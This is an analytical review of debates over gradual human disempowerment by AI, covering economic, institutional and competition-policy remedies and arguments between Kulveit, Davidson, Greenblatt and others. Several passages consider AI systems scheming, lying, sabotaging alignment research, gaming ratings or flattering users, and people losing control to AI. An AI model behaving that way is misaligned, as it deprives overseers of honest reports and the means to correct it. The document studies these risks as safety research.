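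Kulveit and colleagues also propose a progressive tax on AI revenue. Governments would give some of the money to citizens and use the rest to subsidise human work in important fields. They point out that employers pay social security contributions for human workers and must obey minimum wage and safety laws, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. So employers can choose AI for a job that a person would do more cheaply if both carried the same charges.

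Suppose a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year, including $12,000 in payroll tax and similar charges, and an AI does the same work for $45,000. The employer chooses the AI. If the government also puts a $12,000 tax on the AI, it costs $57,000 and the clerk keeps the job. But if the price of the AI then falls to $5,000, the government would need a tax of more than $45,000, over nine times the price, to protect the same clerk. Employers would be tempted to evade a tax that large, for instance by buying the service abroad or relabelling it as ordinary software. A smaller tax would still raise money but would no longer keep people in work.

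The authors admit this difficulty. Limits usually require people to give up something valuable, and the more people give up, the more they gain by getting around the limits. Countries would also have to act together, or the strongest economies might be the ones whose people had lost the most influence. The authors therefore expect limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps" until there is a more robust solution. A stopgap that kept experienced people in their jobs for ten more years could still be worth having if somebody used those years to develop that solution.

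### Moving the burden onto the state

Some remedies repair one institution by relying more on another. The second institution then gains power without gaining any more reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Their main example is a state that supports its citizens with the wealth AI creates.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a third of the population stopped working and buying things in protest, the government would lose about $27 billion, more than a quarter of its revenue, and would have to negotiate.

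Thirty years later, AI does nearly all the work, and the government no longer depends on its citizens. It raises $300 billion, only $15 billion of it from citizens and the rest from AI-run businesses. It pays citizens $150 billion a year, which they now depend on, and most of them are better off than their parents were. If a third of them protest, the government loses at most $5 billion, less than 2% of its revenue, and it could save $50 billion by stopping the protesters' payments.

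Nobody in this example has broken a law or abolished an election, and the payments may continue for generations. A generous government with strong courts might never abuse its position, but citizens now have to rely on its good character or on constitutional rules. The old arrangement gave even a selfish government a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content.

Giving citizens shares in AI companies instead of annual payments would provide them with income of their own, which a finance minister couldn't cut in a budget. But ownership means something only if courts recognise it and police enforce it, so this solution also relies on the state. People have always relied on the state to protect property, but someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, which they couldn't do if their labour had no market value. Shares therefore seem better than payments,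 but they aren't a complete answer.

Burdens can shift in other directions too. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they see and believe. If people guarded against that by getting more direct control of the state, a sudden change in culture could capture the state more easily.

Redistribution still makes sense, because people who have lost their wages need an income, and leaving them without one would disempower them faster. But an AI tax needs its own safeguards, and they would be easier to obtain before the government's revenue comes mainly from AI.

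### Strengthening people's influence

The third group of remedies would give people better ways to steer institutions. Kulveit and colleagues call for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes, but don't say how to design them. Speed matters because AI systems change quickly. If an agency replaces its AI every month and the legislature reviews it once a year, eleven of every twelve versions are never reviewed. A standing panel of randomly chosen citizens could examine each version within two weeks. However, the panel would need a briefing, and an AI would be the cheapest source.

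They also want AI systems or their outputs to meet high standards of human understandability, so that people can navigate law, science and official procedures on their own. A parliament might apply this to a new benefits law by asking fifty claimants what the draft would require of them in ten ordinary situations. If most got several answers wrong, the drafters would have to simplify the law. The drawback is that simpler laws handle unusual cases less well. An AI could instead explain a complicated law to each citizen, but then citizens would depend on the AI's explanation.

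Better forecasting is another proposal. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy and, separately, on what will happen if it doesn't. The difference between the prices is an estimate of the policy's effect. A ministry could use such a market to predict whether automating benefit appeals would make successful claimants wait longer to be paid. These markets work best for outcomes that are easy to count, and there is no agreed way to settle a bet on whether citizens will still be able to influence the ministry in 2045.

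The most ambitious proposal in this group is to redesign institutions to be "robust to human obsolescence". States already look after some people whose work they don't need, including those with very severe disabilities, which counts slightly against the idea that institutions care only about useful people. But those people have relatives and fellow citizens whose work the state does need and who insist on their protection. No state has had to look after an entire population whose work it didn't need.

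Giving individuals more influence won't necessarily produce better results for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because voters' own preferences would be exposed to AI-driven cultural change. They consider it an open problem what it means for a very large and complex system to serve an individual's interests.

### Aligning whole systems

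Their last group of remedies therefore concerns the collective behaviour of people, organisations and AI systems. They suggest calling the field "ecosystem alignment" and drawing on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems.

A hospital, an insurer and a regulator could each use a loyal AI. The hospital's AI would write claims that the insurer is likely to accept, the insurer's AI would look for reasons to reject them, and the regulator's AI would check that both sides had filed the correct documents. Over several years the claims could grow to hundreds of pages, and no patient or doctor could find out why the insurer refused a treatment. Anyone who tested one of the AIs would find it doing what its owner wanted. To fix this, somebody would have to study how the three interact and have the authority to change the rules for all of them.

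Kulveit and colleagues say there is no compelling picture of how very capable AI could become part of society while people kept meaningful influence, and they emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Without such a plan, it is hard to argue for spending large sums on institutional remedies immediately. The case for research is stronger, because a problem that involves economics, law and culture at once will probably take a long time to understand.

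### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like this one leave out much of how societies behave (*Why do we need social singularity*, 2026). He objects that all the feedback in the scenarios makes the danger worse, and that people in them neither interpret what is happening to them nor organise against it. He argues that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over studios' use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the earlier rioters were.

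He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate, so disempowerment may not become "global and permanent" as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Fear of advanced AI might even lead to protests and new laws that change the course of AI development before advanced AI arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity".

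This is a good objection to how smoothly disempowerment proceeds in the story. Kulveit and colleagues discuss unrest mainly to explain why it might fail, and an account that barely considers successful resistance probably overstates how likely disempowerment is.

The best reply is that resistance has often worked because those in power depended on people, and AI would remove that dependence. The Hollywood writers won contract terms on AI because the studios needed scripts. Mass protest can bring down a government when soldiers refuse to fire and officials stay at home. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI surveillance and automated security forces could let a state detect and suppress unrest before it had any effect. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also grants that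 events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. His scenario includes a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and who would defend it.

Much therefore depends on which jobs AI takes first. If it replaces office workers while police and soldiers are still human, the displaced workers will face a state that still needs human cooperation, and they could win lasting protections. If AI takes over surveillance and policing at about the same time, these workers may have little to bargain with. Differences between countries would also matter. A country that kept people in charge could serve as a model for others, but only if it withstood pressure from more automated rivals.

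Jedlička's objection is therefore more about when to act than about whether institutions need remedies. Trade unions, professional bodies and voters can extract promises most easily while employers and governments still need their cooperation. Measures such as protected human roles or a citizen's legal claim to a share of AI wealth depend on that bargaining power, so waiting for the problem to become obvious could make them harder to secure, even if AI systems turn out to be loyal.

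## The view that power will pass to a few people, and its remedies

Davidson and several other researchers expect power concentration, in which control passes to a few people and not, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, to AI systems. They reason that even if AI takes away most people's bargaining power, some people will still own the data centres and sign the laws. As long as AI systems do what their operators ask, they think, structural change will leave most people with little influence and a small group of owners and officials with a great deal.

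### Why some people might keep control

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people will stop earning wages once AI can do all the work, but argues that they could still receive income as owners of capital. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who today are people. If AI systems do receive wages, each must compete with copies of itself that anyone can make by buying more computing power. Their pay would fall towards the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them little to save, and governments could tax what remained. He also sees no reason why competition would force owners to give up ownership, since someone can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

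A critic replied that companies also compete, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the profit and build a lasting lead. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit.

Davidson applies similar reasoning to governments. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and loyal AI advisers would truthfully warn them if they were losing control. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

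Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion but stated what it depends on. He expects people to keep control of their property and governments while three conditions hold:

- AI systems don't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they are aligned.
- No all-out global war breaks out.

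He pointed to today's companies, whose shareholders rarely know what the staff are doing but still receive much of the profit. He challenged Kulveit and colleagues to write a simple story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose power. He put the chance of scheming at perhaps 20% for AI systems that can replace people, and the chance of egregious lying without scheming at perhaps 10%, which together give the first condition a 28% chance of failing. Douglas replied that the second condition would probably fail first, in practice though not in law, because competitive pressure would lead firms to let AI systems make decisions while people kept their titles.

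Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger to ordinary people the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of oil-rich states. They compare large companies as well as governments to rentier states, because with AI neither would depend on the public for income. In the discussion of Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Laine called the curse narrower than gradual disempowerment, since it concerns economic, political and military incentives and leaves out subtle changes in culture. He counted a coup using AI as its most sudden form. In the slower forms, nobody has to break a law or even want more power.

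### Whether owners and officials would really decide

Kulveit replies to Davidson that owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and that formal power can become ceremonial, as the British crown's did. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, he argues, ministers will end up signing whatever the institution produces. If they serve one person, such as the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight.

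Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. A dictator probably could, but a minister in a democracy would need the consent of a cabinet, a legislature and perhaps a court, because constitutions are designed to stop any one person from redirecting the state. The same checks that prevent a dictatorship would make it harder for anyone to take control back from an institution's AI. Davidson also asks why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. It might, in which case people would lose influence without coming to much harm.

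A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper suggested that the powerful might also lose control by trading it away. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rivals would then be under pressure to accept similar terms, since a leader who refused might not stay powerful long enough to benefit from refusing.

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge warns owners of capital that they could lose power as Europe's landed aristocrats did. The aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Duvenaud drew the same comparison when he spoke to Wiblin. Millidge thinks the aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital, since factories and railways soon earned far more than farmland. An index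 fund would not have preserved their dominance, because such funds hold established companies and most of the growth went to new ones, many of which needed little outside money.

Suppose an old elite owns $100 trillion of capital that grows by 5% a year, and a new industry starts with $1 trillion of other people's money and grows by 40% a year. After 20 years the elite has $265 trillion and the new industry is worth $837 trillion, so the elite's share of the total has fallen from 99% to 24%.

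But in the Industrial Revolution the new owners were people too. AI systems could take the place of those owners only if they kept part of what they earned. Millidge argues that they could, because investors who don't understand a fast-changing business can't tell how much of its profit they could demand, so some of it would stay with the AI systems that run the business. One reader of the essay replied that aligned AI would change the comparison completely, as if a large share of the industrialists and their workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocrats. The objection seems right, provided that the AI is that loyal and that its owners are allowed to use it as they like.

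A more immediate problem is that most people own very little of the AI industry. In 2025 Duvenaud pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That has partly changed. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). That is at most $16 billion, or about 1% of a company that the press valued at roughly $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50 a share, a third above the offer price of $83, so people who had to buy on the open market missed that gain. More people may come to own shares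 through index funds and retirement plans, as Revell noted in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026).

Owning AI shares doesn't bring much control. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a structure of five share classes in which investors put in money but don't make the decisions. Anthropic's board must also weigh the company's stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This may be good for safety, but a citizen with a fund of AI shares could earn an income from the industry without having a say in it.

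Davidson's side responded to Duvenaud's example by noting that most AI systems can't legally buy shares in private companies either, so the restriction mainly helps the people who are allowed to invest. Several of the other replies likewise explain well why wealth would move into fewer or different hands, but not how the last few people would lose it. Only the argument about ceremonial power applies to people at the top, and it is more convincing for officials whose powers are divided than for a founder who can switch off the company's servers. Power concentration therefore seems the more likely result of structural change with loyal AI, at least for the first decades.

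### Remedies that keep a person in charge, and remedies that share power

Banning AI systems from owning assets, or requiring a named person to approve important decisions, would help keep at least one person in control. But these measures may do little to stop a few people from controlling everything. A founder who can veto every decision of a million AI agents satisfies a rule that requires a human veto. That founder would also have more power than the head of any present company, because human employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist.

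Measures against concentration have to spread power among many people, and Drago and Laine propose three ways to do this. They would first build defences against pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, partly because they expect a frightened public to accept central control of AI after a disaster. Next, they would spread AI tools that make people more productive, so that workers remain useful for longer and acquire savings and skills. Finally, they would strengthen democracy through campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. Courts and legislatures need to be faster because a government that uses AI could otherwise act long before they could stop it.

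They also want laws that bar AI systems from company boards. Such a ban serves both purposes only if many different people hold the seats.

### How competition policy could limit concentration

An AI service depends on chips, cloud data centres and the models that run there. A company that dominates one of these markets can use its position to dominate another. For example, a cloud provider with its own model could charge rival developers more for computing than it effectively charges itself, until customers had few other models to choose from.

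Merger control lets an authority examine an acquisition in advance and block it or attach conditions. But a cloud provider can gain influence over a model developer without buying it, by investing billions of dollars that the developer then spends on the provider's computing. A stricter measure, structural separation, would bar one company from owning both a cloud business and a model developer. The provider would then have no model of its own to favour, though customers might lose the savings that come from designing chips, data centres and models together.

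An access duty leaves the company intact but requires it to supply rivals with something they need, such as computing power or data, on fair terms. An authority then has to judge what is fair, often using information that only the company can provide. Interoperability rules require a company's products to work with those of its competitors, which makes it easier for customers to switch.

Suppose a ministry pays $1 million a year for its AI. A rival offers the same service for $800,000, but moving the files, permissions and staff routines would cost $1.5 million. The savings would take seven and a half years to cover that cost, so the ministry stays, and its supplier has little reason to respond if officials dislike how the AI behaves. If shared formats cut the cost of moving to $300,000, the savings would cover it in 18 months. A threat to leave would then be credible, and the ministry might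 not have to carry it out.

### What authorities have done

The European Union has gone furthest with interoperability for AI. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes two sets of binding measures that the EU imposed on Google on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online platforms. One set gives competing AI services the same access to Android phones that Google's own Gemini has. It covers 11 features and is based on a duty to provide access free of charge, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice and let it act inside their apps. BTW Media reports that most of the changes must be in Android 18 by 1 August 2027.

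The other set of measures requires Google to give eligible search engines, including chatbots with a search function, anonymised records of what people search for and click on. Recipients may use the data only to improve search, and Google does not have to share its algorithms. Sharing begins in January 2027, though courts can still review both decisions (Law Society Gazette, *Google must act on EU DMA guidance*, 2026). The measures carry no fine because proceedings of this kind don't examine whether a company has broken the law (PPC Land, 2026). A week later, the Commission fined Google €890 million in two other cases, for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

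*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's objection that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone would bypass its safeguards and invite a security disaster. The final decision partly accommodates this worry. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) finds that five features now require certification under a scheme that Google administers, which gives back some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had taken away. A rival could lose months while Google decides whether its assistant is safe. But an assistant that reads the screen and acts in a banking app needs some check, and an independent certifier might have served both security and competition better.

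In July 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was investigating whether Microsoft misled customers when it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, raised the price and obscured a cheaper plan without it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). By October, Microsoft also faced possible "strategic market status" in business software (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog*). That status would let the authority set rules for how the company behaves. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers, a kind of deal that merger control can miss (FTC, 2025).

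These cases matter for concentration because most people and agencies will encounter AI through assistants and office software, where a default setting can decide which company's AI they rely on. The cases have much less effect on who controls the most capable systems. Competition law also protects people chiefly as customers, so it offers little to someone with no income. Even a successful policy could replace three rich AI companies with 20 and still leave the public with no part in any of them. Twenty owners would find it harder than three to act together against everyone else, but more competitors could also mean more unsafe models.

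### Letting outside firms retrain a developer's model

Greenblatt finds it quite plausible that power would concentrate in a smaller group of people, though he ranks misaligned AI as the greater danger. As a remedy, he would extend interoperability from phones and software to AI models. He spent about an hour and a half on his list of remedies.

His first proposal is mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. A law or industry norm would require each AI company to offer outsiders the tools to do this thoroughly. Outside firms could adjust all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and attach probes that read its internal activity, without ever receiving a copy of the weights. Inspectors would check that the company had not tampered with the tools. Alternatively, the company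 would deposit its weights with secure third parties, who would run the tools.

Many firms could then sell versions of the same leading model and compete over how faithfully those versions serve their users. A tenants' association, for example, could choose a version that a firm it trusts has trained to look after tenants. The developer would still be paid for every use, so Greenblatt thinks it could earn about as much as before. He compares the arrangement to rules that make telephone companies open their networks to competitors, and to the many web browsers that share Google's Chromium software. The arrangement would need a filter against uses such as making bioweapons. Otherwise, the developer would sell access as a commodity and could not use its terms of service to control what customers did.

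One critic answered that AI companies owe their power to their profits and to having better models inside the company than the public can use, and that access to fine-tuning changes neither. Greenblatt's list addresses the second point, since he also wants companies to release models more often. Another reader suggested that firms selling fine-tuned versions might capture some of the profit, but that is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's hope that developers would accept the rule because it costs them little. The proposal is better suited to limiting what a developer can make its customers' AI do than to limiting the developer's wealth.

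His other two priorities are AI representatives and public awareness. For awareness he favours transparency, demonstrations of what models can do and regular releases, so that people start to negotiate while they still have power. He explicitly gives several popular ideas a lower priority:

- *Spreading AI tools through the economy.* Businesses already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, and doing so might speed up AI itself.
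- *Open weights.* Models that anyone can download and modify would be hard to keep competitive, and forcing companies to publish very capable ones would be dangerous.
- *AI-assisted contracts and faster government.* He thinks these would help, but that it is difficult to advance them now.
- *Redistribution and the defence of democracy.* He supports both but expects work on them to achieve less at present.
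- *Research on aligning whole civilisations.* It is hard, and AI representatives could do it later.

Laine defended the first item, arguing that even a short period in which AI makes workers more productive would let them enter the next stage with more savings and influence. He also wanted any AI that researches civilisation's alignment to be very carefully aligned to individual people first. The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI advances. If people remain useful for another ten years, their savings could be considerable, but Greenblatt expects AI to advance too fast for that.

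### An AI representative for everyone

An AI representative advises or acts for one person and is loyal to that person's interests. Greenblatt believes that if everyone had a good one early enough, most of the problem would disappear. The representative could invest its owner's savings as skilfully as a billionaire's AI invests a fortune. If it copied the best available strategy, someone with a millionth of the country's wealth could keep that share. It could also warn shareholders that they no longer controlled a company, warn voters that an election would soon stop mattering, and point out its owner's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar.

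Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks giving each person an AI representative would help at the margin but not solve the problem. Companies and states would presumably get representatives too, and could afford far stronger ones. Today a big company can hire better lawyers than you can, but you may still outwit them because they think with human brains. Your cheap AI model would have less chance against one that runs on a thousand times as much computing power. Kulveit's group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding, so nobody knows how large the disadvantage would be.

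Giving individuals equally good models wouldn't remove a company's advantage either, because the company's AI systems can share everything they know, while individuals' AI representatives have owners with different aims. Suppose a landlord lets 100,000 flats on one standard lease. It can spend $1 million, or $10 a flat, on having AI refine every clause. If each tenant spends $10 on having a representative read the lease, the tenants spend as much as the landlord in total, but they get 100,000 quick readings of the same document. If their representatives could pool the money and jointly refuse to sign, the tenants would be the landlord's equals. Some of Kulveit's readers expect AI representatives to coordinate like this better than people can, at least where their owners share values. The law would have to permit it, and the tenants would have to trust each other's AI.

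Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reader proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and let these representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. This would prevent rich people from buying stronger representatives only if the government also banned more powerful private AI. It would also make everyone's representative depend on the government.

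A critic of Greenblatt's list expects those in power to capture any such scheme. A government could impose a reasonable-sounding rule that representatives must obey the law before they obey their owners, and then rewrite the law. Another reader objected that "those in power" include parties, agencies and companies that want different things, and that some would defend the scheme because their rivals were attacking it. This defence is stronger if several of those groups have their own capable AI, which is a reason to want competition between developers even if ordinary citizens never switch supplier.

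The same critic asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots outperform at everything. A strategy that preserves people's share of the country's wealth doesn't help someone who has none. Greenblatt answers that people must get representatives while they still have wages, votes and savings to use. The critic doubts that a representative could help the labourer that early, because weak AI mostly helps people who are already skilled and have time to use it well, and by the time AI can fully make up for a lack of skill, it can also do the labourer's job.

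The gap between when AI can advise workers and when it can replace them may be wider than the critic allows, because reading a contract takes less ability than running a warehouse. A warehouse worker whose job will last three more years could learn from a fairly modest AI that the next pay agreement is probably the last one worth striking over, and that a permanent stake in the company would be worth more than a raise. In the fourth year a far better AI could give the same advice, but a strike would no longer put pressure on the company because it could operate without the workers.

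## Would obedient AI systems solve the institutional problem?

Greenblatt's hopes for AI representatives depend on a broader claim, that people with obedient AI would notice they were losing control of their institutions and stop it. If that is true, most institutional remedies can wait until alignment works. Kulveit and colleagues don't believe it, and if they are right, people could lose control even after alignment succeeds. Much of the argument over which measures should come first stems from this disagreement.

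Greenblatt's claim is conditional. He assumes single-single alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably does what the one person or organisation it serves wants. He also assumes a small alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned AI in place of an unaligned one. Given both, he reasons as follows:

1. People will ask capable AIs what would happen under different ways of running a company or a state.
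2. An honest AI will tell them if an arrangement would leave them powerless.
3. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so they will choose a different arrangement while they still can.
4. If some organisations escape human control anyway, the rest of the world can use courts and other means against them, and they will hold only part of the world's resources.

Greenblatt thinks the ordinary desire for power is enough to keep some people in control, even if nobody is generous or cooperates. He concedes that the argument could fail if everyone pursued power so destructively that nobody had much left, but he has not seen a plausible story in which that happens. He also accepts that most people might not stay in control.

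### Copying an unaligned AI

For this to work, people must be able to keep their influence when competing with AI systems that pursue only influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the usual reason for thinking they can. People with equally capable aligned AI can do anything an unaligned AI can do to gain long-term influence. If the unaligned AI makes money by building chip factories, they can do the same. A group that starts with 99% of the world's resources should then end up with about 99% of the influence over its future.

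Christiano allows for people also wanting to enjoy their wealth. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources and spends all of it on long-term influence, while people hold 99% and spend a tenth of that on influence. The AI then spends 1% of all resources this way and people spend 9.9%, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence.

Christiano regards this as a one-time loss. Once people have set their 9.9 units aside, their AIs can invest them as well as the unaligned AI invests its own, so the ratio between the two funds stays the same however long they grow. The majority might recover some of the loss, for example by taxing savers.

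But the loss would keep growing if people kept spending from the fund. Suppose the AI starts with the same 1% of wealth and people with the same 99%, and both earn 10% a year. The AI reinvests everything, while people spend nine-tenths of their returns, so their wealth grows by only 1% a year. The AI's share rises to about 5% after 20 years and passes half in year 54. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on people dividing their wealth once and leaving the long-term part alone.

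Wei Dai raised a different difficulty. People make mistakes, and an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will respect the mistakes too, whereas an unaligned AI has no such user. Christiano answered that he had in mind a wish closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to a detailed business plan. But he shared the worry in part, agreeing that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

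Some kinds of influence can't be copied in proportion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines a majority vote on how humanity will use the resources of space. A well-advised minority with 30% of the votes could get nothing it wanted, rather than 30% of it.

### One-off and permanent alignment taxes

One of Kulveit's co-authors argued against Greenblatt with a model of two competing teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that B's people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The co-author predicts that Team A will win, and that its people will no longer be in charge by then.

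Greenblatt replied that B's AI could seek power exactly as A's does and still let B's people decide what to do with the proceeds, and that keeping them alive would take few resources once AI was very productive. The two sides seem to have different roles for people in mind. B loses time every week if people must review its decisions, but hardly any if they only own what the AI earns.

Greenblatt then considered what would happen if B still had to solve alignment. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If alignment takes no time, B wins half the time. If B stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a 2 in 6 chance. If the month's work is as likely to succeed as to fail, B's people end up in control in 1 case out of 6, two-thirds less often than if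 alignment took no time. Greenblatt expects B to need this pause only once, because aligned AIs would go on improving the alignment of their successors.

A recurring loss has a very different effect from a one-time loss. Suppose two rivals start with equal resources, which normally grow by 40% a year. The careful one gives up either a tenth of its resources at the start or a tenth of its growth every year, which lowers its growth rate to 36%.

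| Time since the start | Careful rival's share, one-off cost | Careful rival's share, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 47% | 50% |
| 20 years | 47% | 36% |
| 50 years | 47% | 19% |
| 100 years | 47% | 5% |

Someone who expects the one-off cost will mainly want to help careful developers through a dangerous few months or years with alignment research and extra time. Someone who expects the yearly cost will want rules that bind every competitor for as long as the competition lasts, because otherwise careful organisations will dwindle, however well they do at first.

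Greenblatt named this as a crux. His opponent expects the cost to last because of assurance, the work of establishing that a particular system can be trusted. Even a perfectly aligned model must be checked before anyone can responsibly rely on it, and a developer that ships whatever seems aligned saves that expense. Duvenaud has similarly argued that everyone has an incentive to disable or work around safeguards that make a model less useful.

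Assurance is the most convincing source of a permanent tax, since developers replace their models often and must check each new one. AI might greatly reduce the work of checking, but people would need some assurance about the AI doing it. Greenblatt adds that a lasting tax wouldn't necessarily produce the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. He finds it more plausible that the values of AI systems would drift unless people kept devoting resources to preventing it.

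### Whether half-aligned AI can last

A permanent tax is also more likely if AI systems stay somewhat misaligned for decades. Davidson thinks this state is unstable because AIs working on alignment would either improve it with each generation or sabotage it. He expects them to think more than 100 times as fast as people.

A third possibility is that the AIs neither help nor sabotage. They produce work that earns a good rating, but they don't care what happens afterwards and don't try to hide what they did. Davidson thinks people would probably notice and try to fix the problem. The fix might work, or it might produce an AI that does seek power.

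His argument is weaker, as he notes, if more capable AI is also harder to align. Suppose a generation of models starts with 100 faults, and each new generation removes 30% of the faults it inherits. After ten generations, only about 3 remain. But if each generation also takes on more complicated work, which introduces 15 new faults, the number settles at 50, even though nobody has sabotaged anything and the alignment researchers succeed every time at what they set out to do.

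In Davidson's other exception, developers might know how to make AI truthful but decide not to, because customers prefer an AI that flatters them and their political side. If a company won't admit this even to itself, its own staff may be left without honest advice, which would break the second step of Greenblatt's argument. Davidson thinks this is unlikely because customers would demand truthful answers wherever they could check them, truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and employees would have strong reasons to want an honest model for themselves.

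### Loyal to whom, and to which wishes

Kulveit objects that organisations develop and deploy most AI, so most AI will serve organisations. He doubts that anyone seriously tries to align today's models to individual people. He also doubts that leaders control their organisations as fully as Greenblatt assumes. A chief executive or prime minister gets status, money and some power in return for serving the institution's needs, and usually comes to believe in them. Such a leader might ask an AI how to make the company grow but never think to ask whether people will still control it in 20 years.

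Greenblatt agrees that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI to something like a charity's mission statement, but he doesn't expect them to, because they would so obviously be giving up their own power. This is plausible for anyone who can decide alone, but in the government Duvenaud describes, factions keep competing to edit the AI's instructions. Some officials want it to care about world peace, and others want it to put domestic interests first. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, and everyone outside it permanently loses influence, although no official asked for this.

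Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked what an AI would do if the person it served had unwise wishes. He is torn between agreeing with Greenblatt that people don't want disasters and will ask how to avoid them, and a more pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't create wisdom they lack. For example, someone may want a secure old age and also want never to question a cherished belief. Because these preferences conflict, their AI may have followed them as well as anyone could even if the belief ruins them.

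Developers could instead build an AI that gives more weight to what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes would welcome the wisdom, but such an AI would deliberately change its users' minds. Users would not fully control it, so its developers would need to get it right the first time.

A participant in the debate answered Byrnes with Christiano's reasoning that people who ignore good advice will lose influence, while people who take it will keep theirs. On this view, even if only 1% listen, human influence over the future falls a hundredfold once and then stops falling. Byrnes replied that this doesn't help with problems that nearly everyone must solve together. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to keep up oversight of AI, and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race to cut oversight continues. His objection seems right for treaties,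 but it has less force for something like investment, where a sensible person can do well while others do badly.

### Whether smarter agents reach agreement more easily

Even wise owners with loyal AIs could fail to agree with one another. Duvenaud grants that aligned AI might be enough to solve the institutional problem. For him, the empirical crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together". He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also rush to commit irrevocably to hard bargaining positions, or the weaker ones might refuse any complicated deal for fear of eventually losing their power. If agreement is easy to reach, Duvenaud thinks people may be fine. If it is hard, they could walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

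Davidson generally expects coordination to be manageable, but described one way it could fail. Before one country's AI can trust a promise from another country's AI, it has to inspect the other AI's code and training data for hidden loyalties. The second country refuses because nobody has inspected the first country's AI either, and it might pass on what it learns.

Researchers have started to test how language models behave in such situations. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a 20-round game in which ten copies of one model had no reason not to cooperate. Each copy held different pieces of information and always had two tasks open, each requiring four pieces. The copies could request and send pieces for free, and were told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, sharing everything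 it was asked for and submitting finished work immediately. The researchers also ran versions in which software took over either the requesting or the sharing.

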